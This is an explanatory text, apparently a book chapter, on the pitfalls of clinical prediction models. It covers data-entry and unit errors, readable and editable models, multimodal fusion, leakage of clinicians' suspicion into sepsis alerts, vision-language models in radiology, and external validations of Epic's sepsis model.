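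Pias and colleagues trained their models on records that handled missing values differently. If staff had not measured a sign, the software filled in the most recent value or, if there was none, a normal one. It also gave the LSTMs a marker showing which values it had filled in. This way of filling gaps avoids zeros, but some of the "normal" readings were never measured.

The breast cancer tests used every tumour size found in the registry, up to 986 millimetres. A breast tumour almost a metre wide is impossible, and a doctor would assume the number was a code or a typing error. The network predicted that the patient would survive at every size. Because the test included impossible sizes, it is a poor measure of how the network handles real large tumours, but it shows that the network had not learned how big a tumour can be.

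Wrong units can do similar harm. Suppose a nurse enters a normal temperature of 98.6 degrees Fahrenheit in a field meant for Celsius. A clinician would immediately recognise the number as a Fahrenheit reading. But if the training data has a mean of 37 and a standard deviation of 0.7, a model treats the entry as 88 standard deviations above the mean. If a logistic model has even a small negative weight for temperature, −0.1 per standard deviation, the error lowers the predicted log odds of death by 8.8. A patient whose predicted risk should be 20% then gets a prediction of about 0.004%.

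A unit error is harder to spot when the wrong number is plausible. Laboratories report blood sugar in millimoles per litre or milligrams per decilitre, and the second number is 18 times the first. A dangerously high reading of 20 millimoles per litre looks dangerously low if it is entered in a column of milligrams per decilitre. A doctor at the bedside would probably question it, because a patient with so little blood sugar would normally be unconscious. Likewise, 150 pounds entered as 150 kilograms is a possible weight, and it looks wrong only when compared with last month's 68 kilograms or the patient in person.

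### Models that a doctor can edit

Twenty years after the pneumonia project, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of its datasets with a type of model that people can read. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from selected pairs of features:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each f_j is a curve that can take any shape, so a doctor can look at a graph of risk against age or temperature. On this dataset, the researchers did not lose accuracy by using a readable model. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a common method whose predictions are hard to interpret.

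The model again learned that asthma lowers the risk. It learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommend investigating before anyone changes the graphs.

A doctor can correct the asthma term by hand. With the invented numbers from the earlier table, the term is the difference in log odds between a risk of 5% and one of 10%, or −0.75. Setting it to zero gives asthmatics a predicted risk of 10%, the same as everyone else. Their true risk without intensive care is 20%, which requires a term of +0.81. The data doesn't contain that number, so the doctor has to take it from other studies or make an informed guess. Deleting the asthma column and retraining is less predictable, because the records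 also contain wheezing, and the wheezing term might then include part of the asthma effect.

In a 2017 talk, Caruana argued that even a model trained on a million patients with an AUROC of 0.95 is unsafe to use unless an expert can understand and edit it. This standard is hard to meet when a model has many terms. The pneumonia model had 56, which a doctor can read in an afternoon, but a second model, which predicted hospital readmission within 30 days, had more than 4,000. The researchers suggest sorting the terms by importance, but a dangerous term that matters only to a few patients would then be far down the list. Expert review also suits data in tables much better than images, since no doctor can judge a graph of risk against the brightness of one pixel.

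A readable graph can still be ambiguous. In one graph, the risk of dying from pneumonia jumped at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues thought that retirement or a change in health insurance might explain the first jump, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but they could not rule out chance. A doctor who smooths out every part of the graph that looks odd may remove a real effect.

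### Constraints and plausibility rules

Developers can also build a fact into the model before training. A monotonic constraint requires the predicted risk never to fall as a given input gets worse:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′ equals x except for a worse value of that input

A constraint on the coma scale's movement score would have ruled out the predictions of 0.01 and 0.58. Such a constraint works even where the training data contain no cases, whereas giving more weight to the recorded deaths would not help there.

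However, the constraint has to be true. The risk from blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate is U-shaped, so a rule that risk always rises with temperature would hide the danger of hypothermia. Logistic regression in effect imposes such a rule on every input, which is why it could recognise only one extreme of each vital sign. For these signs, developers would need to let the risk fall as the value approaches the normal range and rise beyond it, and a doctor would have to define that range.

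A constraint also can't recover information that treatment has removed from the records. Suppose developers require that asthma never lower the predicted risk. In the invented example, the best fit to the recorded deaths then gives everyone the same risk of 9.5% (95 deaths among 1,000 patients). The model no longer ranks asthmatics as the safest, but it still puts their risk at less than half the true 20%.

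Plausibility rules check a model's inputs without changing the model. Pias and colleagues suggest that a hospital could first apply medical rules to catch patients who are obviously in danger, and pass only the rest to the model. They warn that such rules take a lot of manual work, especially for signs that change over time. MYCIN's "unrecognized response" was a simple check of this kind, and a temperature limit would catch the Fahrenheit entry just as easily.

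The rules should send a suspicious record to a person rather than delete it. A body temperature of 28 degrees may be a typing error, or the patient may have fallen through the ice on a lake. Software that discards extreme values before training removes some of the sickest patients, who are already too few in the data. But strict limits soon leave staff with more queries than they can answer.

### Test cases written by experts

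Test cases made by experts can reveal a fault that held-out cases share with the training data, although they do not repair the model. The tests by Pias and colleagues would have been more convincing if doctors had supplied all the labels, but doctors could not feasibly estimate the risk of death for 177,507 patients.

Pairs of cases take less work to produce. A doctor describes two patients who differ in only one respect and says which is in more danger, without estimating either patient's risk. The coma-scale comparison is a test of this kind. A pathologist could similarly pair a clean placenta slide with the same slide plus a fragment of bladder, and the diagnosis should be the same for both.

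One such pair of patients would have exposed the asthma problem in every model of the 1990s project, including the neural networks that nobody could interpret. The doctor would have had to specify that both patients stay at home, because the asthmatic patient was safer under the hospital's usual care. Someone would also have had to think of testing asthma, which the researchers had not suspected until they saw the rule.

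## Combining written notes with images and measurements

Some of the facts a model lacks are in the patient's record, in notes that doctors and nurses write in ordinary sentences. A model that takes only measurements, diagnosis codes or images as input cannot use these notes.

### What a note contains

In an invented example, a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department feeling weak. The triage note reads: "Kidney transplant five weeks ago, other hospital. Wife says confused overnight, clear this morning. No cough, no pain passing urine. Took paracetamol at 6. Looks unwell, ?early sepsis."

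| In the note | In the codes and measurements | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant five weeks ago | Chronic kidney disease | Drugs that prevent rejection also weaken the body's response to infection |
| Confused overnight, clear now | Alert on arrival | Confusion can be a sign of sepsis even if it has passed |
| No cough, no pain passing urine | Blank | Infection of the lungs or bladder is less likely |
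| Paracetamol at 6 | Temperature 37.4 | The drug may be hiding a fever |
| ?early sepsis | Blank, until someone orders a test | A clinician who has seen him is worried |

A code for kidney transplant exists, but the hospital treating the patient did not do the operation and may not add the code until he goes home. A blank entry for cough could mean that he has no cough or that nobody asked.

A patient's history can change how a doctor reads an image. *Artificial intelligence in pathology* (Hart, 2026) describes a case in which PathChat, a model that takes both images and text, received a picture of abnormal lymphoid tissue with the note "post-transplant patient". PathChat favoured a disorder specific to transplant patients over ordinary lymphoma. This single case does not show how often a note improves the diagnosis.

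Software also has to read the note correctly. A search for the word "cough" would match this man's note but miss that he denies having one. Language models are much better at recognising negation, but they can give a denial too much weight. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* describes tests in which some errors arose when a model gave more weight to a young patient's explicit denial of self-injury than to behaviour in the same note that suggested it. The notes were synthetic and the errors few, so the researchers offer this pattern only as a hypothesis.

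### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Fusion means combining several modalities in one prediction. Write x₁ for the note and x₂ for a scan. The main designs differ in how much processing each modality goes through before the two meet:

| Design | What the shared part receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The inputs themselves | f(x₁, x₂) |
| Intermediate | Features that a separate network computes from each input | g(φ₁(x₁), φ₂(x₂)) |
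| Late | One finished score for each input | s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) |

Early fusion suits inputs that fit in one table. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a system for cardiac intensive care that converts readings from monitors and laboratories to common units and assembles them into a list of 86 numbers every five minutes. A model that receives the whole list can learn any relation among the numbers. A page of text and a million pixels are harder to put into one list, and every position needs a value even if nobody took the measurement.

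In intermediate fusion, each type of data has its own network, and the networks exchange information partway through. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) used a design with these exchanges at several layers. At each of these layers, each network's features are averaged into a short summary, and a small shared network uses both summaries to produce a multiplier between 0 and 2 for every feature. A summary of the note could therefore double the strength of one feature of the scan and switch off another.

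Late fusion is the easiest to build and repair. Developers can train the two models on different patients, replace one without touching the other, and drop a term from the sum when an input is missing. But the note contributes the same amount to the score whatever the scan shows.

Researchers do not use these names consistently. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) call their design late fusion, but it would count as intermediate in the table above because it joins features rather than finished scores and passes them through further layers. Whether a model joins features or scores matters when the answer depends on two facts together.

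### When the answer depends on whether two facts differ

The nerve pathways that control movement cross over, so damage to the left half of the brain usually weakens the right side of the body. Suppose a note records which side of a patient is weak, and a scan shows damage in one half of the brain. A model has to decide whether the damage explains the weakness. To keep the example simple, assume that the four combinations are equally common and the crossing rule has no exceptions:

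| Weak side (note) | Damaged side (scan) | Does the damage explain the weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | No |
| Left | Right | Yes |
| Right | Left | Yes |
| Right | Right | No |

A model given only the note is right 50% of the time, because the correct answer is "yes" for half the patients with left-sided weakness and "no" for the other half. A model given only the scan is also right 50% of the time.

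Now add separate scores. Let a_L and a_R be the note's scores for left and right, let b_L and b_R be the scan's, and let the model answer "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold t. To get all four rows right, it needs

a_L + b_R > t and a_R + b_L > t

a_L + b_L ≤ t and a_R + b_R ≤ t

Adding the first pair gives a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R > 2t, but adding the second pair shows that the same sum is at most 2t, which is a contradiction. So at least one row must be wrong, and late fusion can score at most 75%. It reaches 75% with a_L = b_R = 1, a_R = b_L = 0 and t = 1.5, which gets every row right except the third.

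Ordinary training would not find that solution. Neither fact alone shifts the odds, so the usual loss for probabilities is lowest when every score is zero and the model predicts 50% for everyone.

With left coded as −1 and right as +1, a joint model can score 100% by computing |x₁ − x₂|, which takes two ReLU units. The result is 2 if the sides differ and 0 if they match.

Intermediate fusion can represent this rule too, but only if both networks include the side in their features. If developers first train the scan network by itself to predict the answer, that training doesn't encourage it to keep the side, since the side alone predicts nothing. If the side is lost, joining the scan network to the note network afterwards won't recover it. *MSCR* (2026) describes a related problem in joint training: a model that relies too heavily on one modality uses the information available from that modality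 alone and misses information available only from the two together.

Few real diagnoses depend only on a mismatch between the note and the scan. Usually each carries some evidence and much of it overlaps, so adding their scores can work quite well.

### One modality learned faster than the other

In theory, adding a modality should never make a network worse, because it can set the weights for the new input to zero. Wang and colleagues found that it often does. They trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 videos, using the video frames, the sound and optical flow (a record of how each part of the picture moves). These are the accuracies on held-out videos:

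| Inputs | Joint network | Best single input |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and sound | 71.4% | 72.6% (frames) |
| Frames and flow | 71.3% | 72.6% (frames) |
| Sound and flow | 58.3% | 62.1% (flow) |
| All three | 70.0% | 72.6% (frames) |

The network that used both video frames and sound fitted its training videos better than the network that used frames alone, but it did worse on new videos. It had nearly twice as many parameters. The sound network also began to memorise training cases sooner than the frame network, so one training schedule could not suit both.

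Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each modality its own loss and the combined features another, and weights each loss in proportion to

G / O²

G is how much the loss on held-out cases improves over a stretch of training, and O is how much the gap between training and held-out loss grows. If G is 0.4 and O is 0.2 for the frames, and G is 0.2 and O is 0.4 for the sound, the ratios G/O² are 10 and 1.25, so the frames get eight times the weight. On Kinetics, the method raised the accuracy of frames and sound together to 75.8%, which shows that the sound contained useful information.

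Wu and colleagues proposed another cause, the greedy learner hypothesis, in which a network comes to rely on whichever modality it learns from fastest and then stops learning from the rest. The training formula for the scanner marker shows how this could happen. Each weight changes in proportion to the label minus the predicted probability. For a positive case, that difference starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.01 once the faster modality has raised the prediction to 0.99. The network then learns from the slower modality at a fiftieth of the original speed.

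To measure reliance, they replaced what one network received from the other with its average over the training data, then recorded the relative loss of accuracy:

utilisation = (accuracy with the other modality − accuracy without it) / accuracy with it

One experiment used a model that recognises hand gestures from colour video and from depth, the distance of each point from the camera. Removing depth information from the colour network reduced its accuracy by 63%, while removing colour information from the depth network reduced that network's accuracy by only 1%. The joint model therefore relied almost entirely on depth. A training method that put more emphasis on the type of input the model learned from more slowly improved accuracy on all three datasets tested, including this one.

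Papers from 2025 and 2026 treat the problem as unsolved. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) notes that it arises even when every modality is present and clean. According to *GeoBalance* (2026), a weaker modality can contribute useful evidence early in training but gradually lose that ability as the combined predictor comes to depend on the stronger one. Good overall accuracy can hide this until the stronger input is missing or corrupted. Most remedies either boost the weaker modality's training signal or train the modalities in turn. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) argues that both approaches act only during training and do not correct the finished model's dependence on one input.

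Researchers also disagree about how much balance to aim for. *Beyond Forced Modality Balance* (2026) proposes relative balance between modalities instead of forcing them to be equal. The measurements in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) support caution about equality. The researchers tested how accurately a simple classifier could predict the label from each modality's features, and counted a gap in accuracy above 0.15 as high imbalance. CREMA-D, which contains clips of actors expressing emotions, had a gap of 0.268 because sound dominated. Two other datasets also counted as highly imbalanced, but there models that used only the text came within about one percentage point of those that used everything, so it is reasonable for a model to mostly ignore the pictures on such data.

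The size of the gap also depends on chance. On the Twitter15 dataset, the gap averaged 0.150 with a standard deviation of 0.096 over five training runs, so the same procedure could produce a balanced model in one run and an unbalanced one in another.

### Missing inputs, mismatched times and few complete patients

Missing inputs affect each design differently. A late-fusion model can leave out the missing score. An early-fusion model needs a substitute value, which the network may treat as a real measurement. Developers often train a network to work with the remaining inputs by hiding one modality at random during training, but this cannot replace evidence that only the missing input contained. If the brain scan is missing in the example above, no model can do better than 50%, so it is sensible for the model to abstain.

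Timestamps cause a subtler problem, which *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists among the challenges of combining sources. Suppose a doctor opens a note at 13:30, adds the result of a scan at 16:00 and signs at 17:55. If the database stores the finished text under 13:30, a model trained to predict at 14:00 will learn from a scan that had not happened yet. It will do well on held-out records, which have the same mistake, and worse at the bedside, where the note is still unfinished at 14:00. Laboratory results have a similar gap between when a nurse takes the blood and when the result arrives.

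Few patients have every type of data. Suppose that of 100,000 patients, 40% have an X-ray, 50% have a usable note and 5% have a genetic test. If these were independent, only 1,000 patients (1%) would have all three. In practice, staff order more tests for patients who are very ill or hard to diagnose, so patients with complete data do not represent everyone else.

A model can learn about each modality from patients who have only that one, but such data may not be enough to learn how the modalities relate. In the brain example, suppose one hospital supplies notes with answers, another supplies scans with answers, and in both sets the answer is "yes" half the time for each side. The rules "yes if the sides differ" and "yes if the sides match" then fit the data equally well, and adding more unpaired patients would not change that. Choosing between the rules would require background knowledge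 that the pathways cross, or at least a few patients with both a note and a scan.

### COMPOSER-LLM: reading notes when the measurements are uncertain

Shashikumar and colleagues' sepsis model, COMPOSER, uses vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data, and abstains on unfamiliar records. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, published in 2025, describes an extension, COMPOSER-LLM, that also uses written notes when a record is familiar but the risk is still uncertain.

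Each hour, COMPOSER gives the patient a score between 0 and 1. Above 0.75, the system raises an alarm without looking at the notes. Below 0.5, it does nothing. Between these values it takes the following steps:

1. Software cuts the notes written so far into overlapping chunks and retrieves the five most relevant to a particular sign, such as fever or a history of fluid loss.
2. Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, reads the chunks and answers yes or no, with a short justification. It does this three times for each sign, and the majority answer counts.
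3. A calculator uses the signs to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis.
4. The system raises an alarm if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a "suspicion of bacterial infection".

The calculator uses Bayes' rule. For a disease D and M signs,

P(D | signs) = P(D) × P(sign₁ | D) × … × P(sign_M | D) / P(signs)

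The multiplication assumes that the signs are independent once the disease is known. If two signs are each three times as likely in sepsis as in another condition, multiplying them gives nine to one in favour of sepsis, even if both reflect the same drop in blood pressure. As published, the formula includes only signs that are present, so "no cough" in the transplant patient's note would not affect the result.

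The researchers tested the system at two emergency departments of the University of California San Diego, first on past records from October to December 2023 and then on live data from May and June 2024:

| | COMPOSER, past records | COMPOSER-LLM, past records | COMPOSER, live | COMPOSER-LLM, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.6% | 52.9% | 25.1% | 58.2% |
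| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.037 | 0.0087 | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

Based on the figures for past records, a 20-bed unit would have about 4 false alarms a day instead of 18. Performance held up in the live test, where the system had to read each note as it stood, even if it was unfinished. But staff did not see the system's alarms during the test, so it provides no evidence about patients' outcomes.

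COMPOSER-LLM performed much worse when the language model was simply asked whether the patient had sepsis, instead of being used to produce the ranking. On past records, this version had a sensitivity of 34.4% and a positive predictive value of 35.1%. Scores above 0.75 triggered alarms in both versions, so those alarms can account for at most 34.4 of the 72.1 points of sensitivity achieved with the ranking. COMPOSER-LLM therefore needed the notes to catch more than half of the patients it caught.

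The gain in positive predictive value is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers counted correct and false alarms by different rules. Sepsis anywhere in the top five conditions counted as a correct alarm for a septic patient, but it had to rank first to count as a false alarm for a patient without sepsis. The system as designed would alert staff whenever sepsis was in the top five. Suppose it correctly flags 10 septic patients, but also ranks sepsis first for 9 patients without it and second to fifth for another 10. The published rule gives a positive predictive value of 10/19, or 53%, but nurses would see 29 alarms, of which 34% were correct. A simpler version estimated the likelihood of sepsis without ranking it against other conditions, so this rule could not inflate its result. Its positive predictive value was 31.9% on past records and 36.3% live, still better than COMPOSER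 alone.

The study included only patients whose COMPOSER score exceeded 0.5 at least once, so its sensitivity does not count septic patients with consistently low scores as misses. The transplant patient could be one of them. If his near-normal measurements kept his score at 0.4, the system would never process the note that explains why he is in danger.

### When the note contains the doctor's suspicion

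The most informative phrase in the transplant patient's note is "?early sepsis", but a model that reads it may be copying the judgement it is meant to anticipate. This is an objection to the whole approach. Researchers call it leakage when a model's inputs include information that would not be available or useful at the time of prediction.

The definition of sepsis strengthens the objection. The San Diego team's sepsis label required signs of organ dysfunction and a clinical suspicion of infection, which the team defined as a blood culture plus at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. A doctor who suspects infection writes it in the note, then orders the culture and the drugs, so the note predicts the label partly because the same person produces both.

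In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 170 have sepsis. The doctor suspects infection in 90% of them and in 10% of the others, which makes 153 correct suspicions and 83 wrong ones. A model that only repeats the doctor's suspicion would have a sensitivity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 65%, both higher than COMPOSER-LLM's, but it would give the doctor no new information.

In one of the study's analyses, clinicians' suspicion, as shown by their orders, raised the predictive value about as much as the notes did. COMPOSER alone, which does not use notes, had a positive predictive value of 22.6% among all patients and 55.4% among those for whom staff had ordered both a culture and antibiotics within six hours of each other.

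The researchers defend the remaining false alarms with a chart review of 50 patients who triggered one. Two physicians on the team agreed that 31 of them (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection. The abstract describes these patients as having bacterial infections, which is a stronger claim than the review supports, because the physicians judged only whether an infection was suspected. A high figure is also to be expected, since the system raises an alarm in the uncertain range only when it finds such a suspicion in the notes.

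The model had little time to give an early warning. Its predictions began two hours after triage, and the median time from triage to the onset of sepsis was 3.2 hours in the past records and 2.3 hours in the live data. For many patients, the doctor would have been starting to suspect sepsis around the time the alarm went off.

An alarm that repeats a doctor's written suspicion can still be useful, because a nurse or the doctor on the next shift may not have read the note, or the doctor who wrote "?early sepsis" may have forgotten to order the culture. Such an alarm is a reminder, so the hospital should judge it by whether treatment starts sooner. To test whether the model also detects sepsis before the doctor does, researchers could count only the alarms that come before both the first written suspicion and the first order, or remove sentences about suspected infection and measure how much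 accuracy drops.

Clinicians' judgement can also reach a model through data other than written notes. Boulanger's system for cardiac intensive care had an AUROC of 0.816 on 5,049 held-out patients from a public database. When he used only the 29 columns that record how staff documented and managed a patient, with no physiology, the AUROC was 0.767, which preserves 84% of the full model's advantage over chance. Removing those columns from the full model lowered its AUROC by only 0.007. The remaining columns evidently contain most of the same information, either because physiology predicts deterioration on its own or because the choice of which measurements to take also reflects the staff's concern.

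### Vision-language models in radiology

A related problem is that general-purpose models that accept both images and text can reach a plausible diagnosis from the text while making little use of the image. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models on 180 radiographs, CT scans and MRI scans. Each case was a single image that clearly showed the decisive finding. Each model received every image twice, once with only the question "What is the most likely diagnosis?" and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint.

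| | Image only | Image with clinical context |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 134 of 1,260 (10.6%) | 302 of 1,260 (24.0%) |
| Response with a made-up finding | 1,026 of 1,260 (81.4%) | 849 of 1,260 (67.4%) |

Between December 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used models including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gemini 2.0 was the most accurate, at 29.2% over both conditions. Developers have since replaced these three models with several newer generations, so the results don't show how accurate current models are.

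The researchers read the responses and found that all the models often emphasised the clinical text over the image. Many responses cited symptoms or age as the reason for a diagnosis without mentioning any specific feature of the image. Radiologists use a patient's history too, but they also examine the image. The clinical context also turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones.

This is at most weak evidence that the model relies on text, because a model's explanation may not match what produced its answer. The longer prompt also named the type of image and asked which finding supported the diagnosis, so the clinical details may not account for all of the improvement.

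Removing the image would be a more direct test. If the models scored 22% from the text alone, the image would be contributing 2 points of the 24. If they scored 5%, they would be combining the two sources effectively, since neither alone would come close to 24%. Von der Stück and colleagues did not run this test. Wu and colleagues cite work from 2016 to 2020 in which such checks showed that models answering questions about pictures ignored the picture and relied on patterns in how questions and answers go together.

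Newer models score far higher on examinations. von der Stück and colleagues cite a radiology board examination with many images on which Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 76.0% and OpenAI's o3 scored 75.0%, while human candidates averaged 72.9%. But scores depend heavily on the test's format. ChatGPT-4o scored 59% on one set of board questions with images, but 19.9% in a different study that gave it only images and asked for a diagnosis. Because a high examination score doesn't show how much the wording of the questions helped, the same check with the images removed is needed here too.

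### Contextual errors

In *One Patient, Many Contexts*, Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) use the broader term "contextual errors" for mistakes of this kind. These are outputs that look appropriate given the medical record but are wrong because the model missed or misunderstood the patient's circumstances or the setting. *Nature Medicine* published the paper in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*.

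Li and colleagues trace these errors to two causes. Models trained at one hospital or on one population meet different patients elsewhere, and many models learn from general literature, examination questions or narrow tasks that omit the complications of real care. They illustrate the result with three situations:

- A patient with a rare disease has both neurological and lung symptoms. A neurologist and a lung specialist each consider the causes familiar in their own field, and neither looks for one disease that explains both.
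- An international risk score gives different results to patients with similar health, because its developers did not calibrate it to how common the disease is, or how care works, in each region.
- A patient with severe symptoms has not followed up on a referral to a cancer specialist. The clinician reminds the patient to book an appointment, although the patient may live far from the clinic or be unable to take time off work.

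Retraining a model for every specialty, region and clinic would need labelled data that few hospitals have. Writing better prompts takes time and expertise that an emergency department may lack, and retrieving documents helps only if someone has already collected suitable ones. Li and colleagues instead propose context switching, in which a model changes how it uses its existing knowledge to suit each case, without retraining.

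For data, they recommend records from varied regions and a shared library of prompts that show how reasoning should change between specialties. For the models, they suggest parts that specialise in different modalities or tasks, with a controller that selects among them. Such a system might classify a tumour from tissue slides when they are available, and otherwise from laboratory values and notes. For evaluation, they want tests with new combinations of modalities, and measures such as whether patients attend the appointments a system recommends.

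The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. In two of its three situations, clinicians make the error, so these examples illustrate contextual errors but don't show how often models make them. Li and colleagues are also optimistic about combining modalities that never occur together in training, such as heart tracings and genetic variants when no training patient had both. That can work when each modality adds its own evidence. But when the meaning of one depends on the other, as with the weak side and the damaged side, the separate data do not determine the answer, and the model needs the connecting fact from a textbook or an expert.

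Context switching also requires the context to be in the input. Even a flexible model cannot adapt to the cancer patient's lack of transport to the clinic if nobody has recorded it. For this patient, Li and colleagues propose a chatbot that monitors symptoms at home and shares the conversations with the medical team. It could also ask why the patient missed the appointment, and the answer would be in the record for the next model or doctor.

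## What happened when models were used in hospitals

A model in daily use scores patients while their records are still incomplete, and staff may act on the scores. The best-studied example is the sepsis model that Epic Systems built into its medical record software. A weakness in one of Epic's models can affect hundreds of hospitals, because the company had 41.3% of the inpatient market in 2025 (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*).

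### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Version 1, released in 2018, is a logistic regression that Epic developed on records from three health systems. It gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. One of its inputs is whether the patient has received antibiotics. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alarm threshold between 5 and 8.

A University of Michigan study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), drew wide attention to the model. It tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model's sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%. Of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of those and 159 without sepsis, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis.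 HealthDay (2021) reported that only 7% of the sepsis cases were patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Part of the gap comes from how Epic labeled sepsis cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. These codes record that a patient had sepsis during the stay, but not when it began. A test based on them can therefore credit the model for a high score that came after the diagnosis.

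Patel and colleagues pooled three external validations of version 1 and obtained an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Their total of 922,754 counts hospital stays, though the abstract calls them patients. The 2021 study, for example, contributed 38,455 stays by 27,697 people. The total probably also counts some stays twice, because two of the three validations took place at Michigan and both cover 2019.

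In the third validation, which covered nine hospitals in one network, the AUROC varied widely between hospitals. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the least sepsis (4% and 4.8%). A higher rate of sepsis does not by itself lower the AUROC, so a more likely explanation is a distribution shift in which hospitals with a lot of sepsis also have sicker patients in general, whose measurements look more like those of septic patients.

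Not all of Epic's models fell short in this way. Its Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 in seven external studies, compared with Epic's own figure of 0.80.

### Scores from before and after clinicians act

Clinicians often start treating sepsis before the patient meets the formal definition. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much of version 1's accuracy came from scores that arrived too late to be useful. For each of 77,582 stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, they took the highest score within three different periods. They counted treatment as orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which staff use to judge how severe sepsis is.

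| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before that and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row covers the same model and patients. In 84.8% of the septic stays, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the definition, so staff had already begun to act on suspected sepsis when the model produced many of the scores in the middle row. Jenna Wiens, the senior researcher, suspected that some of the model's inputs encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", according to Becker's Hospital Review.

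The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 overstates this reliance, because less data is also available for an earlier prediction. Septic patients' records contained a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patients met the definition of sepsis. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The difference between the two falls, about 0.06, is a rough estimate of how much Epic's model gained from data on clinicians' actions.

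Version 1 was no more timely in two county emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits in 2023, when the alarms were live. The model raised an alarm in 7,183 of them. Sepsis followed within six hours of 7.6% of the alarms, and 31.4% were for patients who had sepsis at any time during their stay. Half of the alarms for septic patients came after the sepsis had begun.

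The reported sensitivity for the six-hour period, 14.7%, is also an overestimate. It is 550 correct alarms divided by 3,730 septic patients, which leaves out another 1,703 whose alarm came at some other time. Including them lowers the sensitivity to 10%.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It is a set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1.

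Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters, which include visits to the emergency department that did not lead to admission. All four health systems had retrained the model before they switched it on. To compare them, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of septic patients:

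| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 1 was still running unseen at the same sites, so the two versions could be compared fairly. Version 1's AUROC there ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. It also depended much less on clinicians' actions. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. For the septic patients it caught, the median time between its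 warning and that first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

False alarms remain common. At 60% sensitivity, between about three and seven patients without sepsis triggered an alarm for each patient with sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given MetroHealth a positive predictive value of about 50%.

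The thresholds did not transfer between hospitals either. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of septic patients at Michigan, while the threshold that caught 60% at Emory was 37. A hospital that copied the threshold of another hospital using the same product could miss most of its septic patients or overwhelm its nurses with alarms.

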